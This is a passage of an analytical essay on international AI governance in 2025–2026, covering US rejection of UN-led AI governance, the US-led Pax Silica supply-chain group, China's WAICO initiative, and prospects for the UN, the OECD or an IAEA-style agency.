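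In February 2025 the United States, under the second Trump administration, refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The United Kingdom also refused, while China signed. The declaration was voluntary and could not have bound American companies, so the US refusal was a bad sign for those who had hoped that non-binding agreements would keep the country involved.

In June 2026 US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told a summit in Washington that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was referring to the UN and to WAICO, which China was about to launch.

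The summit was for Pax Silica, a group that the United States started in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Another American official, Jacob Helberg, used the summit to promote "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant that countries should contribute to new technology alongside trusted partners rather than try to build every part of the supply chain at home. By the end of the summit, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including the EU and Germany, and the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

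Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, so it does not replace the five bodies' work on safety. In July, participants in a discussion that Brookings summarised said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Several questioned what the group had to offer without a public plan.

The American rejection is less complete than Landau's speech suggests. The United States remains in the G7 and the OECD. Less than two weeks after the speech, a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. Washington is apparently still willing to present its views at the UN, as long as the UN doesn't try to govern AI.

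This makes a nuclear-style agency very unlikely for now, since it would have little purpose without the country that has most of the computing power. It also complicates plans to strengthen the existing bodies, which would struggle to agree on common goals. The OECD is less exposed than the UN because the United States is a member and has long favoured it. But the OECD works by consensus, so American opposition could stop it from adopting anything stricter.

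#### China

China has supported the UN more consistently, from its speech to the Security Council in 2023 to its vote for the Scientific Panel in 2026. China gives up little by doing so, since it belongs to none of the other four bodies, and it can contrast itself with Washington.

China supports the UN but may not support a powerful UN agency. It wants each country to govern AI according to its own conditions, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Advocates of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore have to persuade both governments, even though only one openly opposes the UN's role.

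WAICO is meant to support the UN's work, but it could also compete with the UN for developing countries' attention. Participants in the Brookings discussion described it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had helped other countries more through its freely available models than through diplomacy. This was an early and perhaps unsympathetic judgement, since WAICO had only just been created and the participants spoke anonymously at an event run by an American think tank. Several also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together divide countries into two camps.

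In 2024 Roberts and colleagues saw some reason for optimism in China's growing contact with the OECD and its presence at Bletchley Park. The Brookings participants, however, doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September 2026 unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the existing bodies without writing new frameworks. That is close to the stronger regime complex that Roberts and colleagues wanted. This coordination would take more time than the UN currently has, because the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.
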